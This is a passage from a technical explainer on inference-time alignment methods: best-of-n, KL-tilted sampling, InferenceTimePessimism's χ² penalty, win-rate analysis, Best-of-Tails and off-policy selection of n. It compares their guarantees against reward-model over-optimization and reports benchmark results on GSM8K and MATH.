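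```
ε · √( C∞·log(B/ε) )
```

This matches the general limit, apart from the logarithm, whenever C∞ is about as small as C. In the example with flawed responses, if π_c always returns a good response, C and C∞ both equal 10, and best-of-64 comes within 0.002 of π_c's quality.

### Two objections to the tilted policy

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives two reasons not to aim for the KL-regularized optimum when the reward model is imperfect.

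No choice of β guarantees that the tilted policy's regret is of order ε·√C, a result the paper takes from earlier work on training with other penalties. In the example, ε·√C is 0.03, but the tilted policy's regret against a policy that always returns good responses is at least 0.14 for every β.

Making the reward model ten times as accurate lets the developer lower β by only about a third. If a share ε² of responses score 1 too high, they contribute ε to the typical (root-mean-square) error. Exponential weights multiply their share by up to exp(1/β), so these responses can dominate the output once β falls below 1/log(1/ε²). That limit is 0.109 for ε = 0.01 and 0.072 for ε = 0.001.

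The tilted policy needs a reward model without large errors, even rare ones. Aminian and colleagues, who study soft best-of-n with an imperfect reward model, use a measure of error that reflects this. In terms of the temperature β, it is

```
β · log E_{y∼π0}[ exp( (q(y) − r(y))²/β ) ]
```

For large β this is the ordinary mean squared error, and as β approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error of any response. In the example at β = 0.1, it is 0.116, while the mean squared error is 0.0001.

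Aminian and colleagues conclude that soft best-of-n reduces over-optimization compared with best-of-n, especially when the reward model is poor. In the example, this holds only when n is very large. Soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as n grows. At β = 0.13, the tilted policy has a higher average quality than best-of-n once n exceeds about 12,000, but a much lower average quality than best-of-64.

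The other objection to exact sampling is that it needs too many draws. For scores between 0 and B, the tilted policy's density ratio is at most exp(B/β). The paper states that the ratio is in general at least exp(B/β), and so wrongly concludes that rejection sampling needs at least that many draws. In the pass/fail task with a 5% pass rate, exact sampling at β = 0.1 takes 20 draws, while exp(B/β) is 22,026.

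Still, the objection holds for rewards whose highest values are rare. On the bell curve with σ = 2β and a cutoff at 5σ, exact sampling from the tilted policy takes about 3,000 draws. A policy with a χ² penalty and the same average reward takes about 60. (Best-of-27 also has this average reward, so the cheaper target is still twice as expensive as best-of-n.)

### InferenceTimePessimism

The paper's alternative replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, using the same χ² as before, the variance of the density ratio under the reference model. The new target maximizes

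```
E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − (η/2) · χ²(π‖π0)
```

where η plays the role that β has in the KL objective. The solution is

```
π(y) = π0(y) · max( r(y) − λ, 0 ) / η
```

with the number λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ never appear, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. In the example with flawed responses, η = 0.02 puts λ just above 0. A flawed response then has five times the weight of a good one, since its score is five times as high, and flawed responses are too rare for that to matter.

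The name InferenceTimePessimism comes from pessimism in reinforcement learning, the practice of distrusting value estimates where data are scarce. Average coverage is 1 + χ², so the penalty directly limits the factor by which the reward model's error can grow. The algorithm runs as follows:

```
draw n responses from π0(·|x) and score them
find λ such that max(r − λ, 0)/η averages 1 over these responses
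repeat up to n times
    draw y from π0(·|x)
    accept y with probability max( r(x, y) − λ, 0 ) / (B − λ)
if none was accepted, return one further draw
```

Finding λ takes little more than sorting the scores. The acceptance step is ordinary rejection sampling with different weights, so the expected number of draws per accepted sample is the largest density ratio, (B − λ)/η. Because scores are never negative, the weights would average more than 1 if λ were less than −η, so this ratio is at most 1 + B/η. Halving η roughly doubles this limit, whereas halving β squares the corresponding KL limit, exp(B/β).

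If n is at least of order B/η, up to logarithms, the algorithm's regret satisfies

```
regret ≲ ε·√C + η·C + ε²/η
```

The second term is the loss from selecting too weakly, and the third is the loss from trusting the scores too much. Setting η = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε·√C, which is the best possible order. This takes about B·√C/ε draws, or roughly 316 in the earlier calculation with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, compared with 100 for the best n. The paper proves that every method needs on the order of 1/ε draws to reach the limit.

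Drawing more responses with η fixed never pushes regret above the bound. The paper calls this property scaling-monotonic and contrasts it with best-of-n, where n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Rejection sampling from the tilted policy also separates computation from selection strength. With a correct reward bound, extra draws bring the output closer to the tilted policy at the chosen β but never beyond it. The χ² penalty also provides a target that tolerates rare large reward errors.

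A developer who wants the guarantee must know C and ε to set η, and usually knows neither.

### Tests on mathematics and chemistry

The experiments in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* used GSM8K (school mathematics), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 competition problems from MATH. The reference models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and four reward models of different sizes scored the answers. For each question, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses and ran each method on 50 random subsets of them.

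The table gives the relative change in accuracy over a single response for one reference model, Mistral-7B. It compares InferenceTimePessimism at its best η with best-of-n at n = 8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K, Pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, Pessimism | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
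| Llama-RM (3B) | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-8,192 is worse than taking the first response. With ArmoRM on GSM8K, best-of-8,192 beats InferenceTimePessimism by more than ten points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.8.

The paper reports 44 such comparisons across four reference models. InferenceTimePessimism has the higher accuracy in 28, best-of-n in 15, and one is a tie. The outcome depends largely on the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism leads in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, while best-of-n leads in 14 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

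The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers tuned η but not n. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is tuned too, which they attribute to uniform coverage. Answers to these questions are either right or wrong, so a policy that draws evenly from the right answers has C = C∞, and the theory predicts that best-of-n will do well in that case. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs.

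The ten-point loss with ArmoRM is probably due to the values of η tested. When the algorithm reuses one pool for both steps, as it did here, a small enough η gives a positive weight only to the highest-scoring response, so the algorithm becomes best-of-n. A wider search over η should therefore have closed the gap.

### The case for judging by win rate

Adam Block, one of the paper's authors, later wrote a partial rebuttal with Ved Sriraman. They argue that average quality is often the wrong measure. Outside tasks with checkable answers, people judge responses by comparing them, and reward models are trained on such comparisons. Responses may not have a true numerical quality. Doubling every score also changes the squared error ε², although best-of-n still returns the same response.

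They therefore measure success by the win rate against the reference model and define the reward model's error as

```
ε_pw = the chance that r and q disagree about which of two
       responses from π0 is better
```

A case where only one of them reports a tie counts as half a disagreement. The regret is now the difference in win rate between π_c and the sampler. For best-of-n, writing L for log(1/ε_pw), they prove

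```
regret ≲ n·ε_pw·L + E_{n/L}(π_c‖π0)
```

The last term is the excess of π_c over n/L times the reference model, the same quantity that limited every selection rule earlier. The proof starts from a version of π_c with a capped density ratio, which rejection sampling can approximate from n draws. Best-of-n gets at least as high a reward-model score from the same pool. The density ratio of best-of-n to the reference model is at most n, so the reward model is wrong on comparisons involving best-of-n's responses at most n times as often as on those involving the reference model's.

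A matching lower bound holds for every selection method, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to the logarithm. The problems where best-of-n loses average quality involve rare responses that greatly affect the average. Each such response counts as only one win or loss in a win rate.

Over-optimization is still possible. In the example with flawed responses, where ε_pw is about 0.00011, best-of-64 wins 95% of comparisons with the reference model, counting ties as half, but best-of-8,192 wins only 67%.

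To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalize the excess over m times the reference model:

```
maximize E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − B · E_m(π‖π0)
```

There is no charge until a response appears more than m times as often as under the reference model. Beyond that point, each unit of probability costs B, and no response can earn more than that. The best policy therefore raises the highest-scoring responses to exactly m times their original frequency until it has used up all the probability. This is the earlier threshold rule for the top 1/m, which the sampler approximates with a pool of N draws. Its regret is at most of order

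```
E_m(π_c‖π0) + m·ε_pw + 1/N
```

so a larger N never hurts. The developer still has to choose m, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to stay dominant where this protection is not needed.

The guarantees are weaker when the opponent is a different model, as in benchmarks that compare responses with those of GPT-4. The reward-error term is then multiplied by the largest density ratio between the opponent and the reference model, which could be very large for long answers.

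### Why the two theories disagree

Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than their threshold rule in win rate, even with the best η. The example shows this if we lower both the score and the quality of the good responses from 0.2 to 0.001. This change doesn't affect the order of the responses, ε or ε_pw.

Best-of-64 still returns a good response 99% of the time, and the threshold rule with m = 10 does so 99.9% of the time. The χ² method now gives a flawed response about 1,000 times the weight of a good one, which offsets the rarity of flawed responses. As a result, the method returns a good response at most half the time, and its win rate is 70%, compared with 95% for the threshold rule. The tilted policy still returns a good response about 10% of the time, no better than the reference model.

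The χ² method loses only 0.0005 in average quality. If a quality difference of 0.001 is trivial, ignoring it is right. But the loss is serious if raters reliably prefer the good responses and the difference is only 0.001 because of how the reward model happened to be scaled. The two theories lead to different recommendations because only one treats the size of a reward difference as meaningful.

Their assumptions about the reward model also differ, and neither implies the other. Doubling a perfect reward model's scores leaves ε_pw at zero but can make ε arbitrarily large. Adding a little noise to the scores of responses of nearly equal quality changes their order, so ε_pw can be large while ε is close to zero. Sriraman and Block show that a small ε_pw is not enough to guarantee a small loss in average quality. It guarantees even less for the tilted policy, because that policy depends on the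 gaps between scores.

### Adjusting to the spread of the top scores

A method could also adapt to each prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between exponential and linear weights by looking at how the highest scores are distributed. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap below the maximum as

```
P( 1 − r ≤ u ) ≈ u^(1/κ)
```

When κ is large, many responses score close to 1, which they call a heavy tail. Their analysis of upper bounds on regret favors linear weights in this case, because exponential weights add risk for little gain. When κ is small, such scores are very rare, and the analysis favors exponential weights, because the sampler must pick out a few exceptional responses.

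The method draws n responses and estimates κ from the K highest scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes. It then sets α and the weight of each response:

```
κ̂ = average over the top K of log( (1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i)) )
α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀)
weight = ( 1 + (α − 1)·r/β )^(1/(α−1))
```

Here r_(i) is the ith highest score, and κ₀ is a reference value, such as the median estimate over all prompts. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/β), and at α = 2 it is linear in r. The method then picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to its weight, as soft best-of-n does.

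Hsu and colleagues tested their method on the same three benchmarks with up to 1,024 draws, and on AlpacaFarm, using a second reward model as a substitute for human preferences. They report that best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lost quality, while InferenceTimePessimism leveled off early. They also report that their method reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline afterward.

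The early plateau may have a simpler cause than the χ² penalty. Their formula for InferenceTimePessimism makes each response's weight proportional to r and omits the cutoff λ, so η cancels and has no effect. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these weights give the same distribution as best-of-2, however many responses the sampler draws. The original method can select much more strongly because it can discard every response that scores below a chosen level.

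The Hill estimate also uses only the reward model's scores, so it cannot show whether the high scores are correct. A prompt with a few excellent responses can produce the same κ̂ as one with a few overrated responses. Hsu and colleagues note that the estimate is noisy below about 50 draws and that the rule for α is a heuristic.

### Choosing n from measured quality

Information about reward errors has to come from outside the reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose n from a log of past use. For each prompt, the log contains one response from the reference model and a measure of its quality, such as user feedback. The developer can use this log to find out how well best-of-n would work without deploying it.

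The idea is to count each logged response as often as best-of-n would have returned it. For long answers, the weight is the earlier n·F(y)^(n−1), which depends only on the response's rank. The developer can estimate F(y) by drawing extra responses to the same prompt and scoring them, without access to the model's probabilities. The estimated quality of best-of-n is then the average over the log of

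```
predicted quality of the best-of-n response
  + n·F(y)^(n−1) · ( measured quality of y − predicted quality of y )
```

The predictions may come from any model. The second line corrects their errors on average and adds little noise when the predictions are good. In simulations with a deliberately poor predictor and n = 256, using the predictions alone gave an average error of 0.369. With the correction, the average error was 0.003 and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

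Schweisthal and colleagues offer two ways to use these estimates to choose n. The first picks the n with the highest estimated quality. The second, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence limit for each n on the gain over a single draw, adjusted for comparing many values of n. It picks the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is positive. With enough data, the chance that the chosen n is worse than a single draw is at most a level set in advance.

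Both proposed rules were tested on GSM8K with three reference models. For Qwen3.5-4B scored by a version of OASST, always using n = 256 often reduced accuracy, as did choosing n from uncorrected predictions. Both proposed rules did much better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

This approach does not require knowing C or ε, but it selects one n for all prompts. It should also work for choosing β, since a response's weight under the tilted policy is exp(r/β)/Z and the extra draws give an estimate of Z.

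Its main weakness is at large n, where nearly all the weight falls on a few logged responses. In a log of 1,000 responses, only about four rank in the top 1/256 for their prompts. Rare errors are even harder to detect. A log of this size has less than a 10% chance of containing any of the flawed responses from the example, even though they make up over half the output of best-of-8,192.
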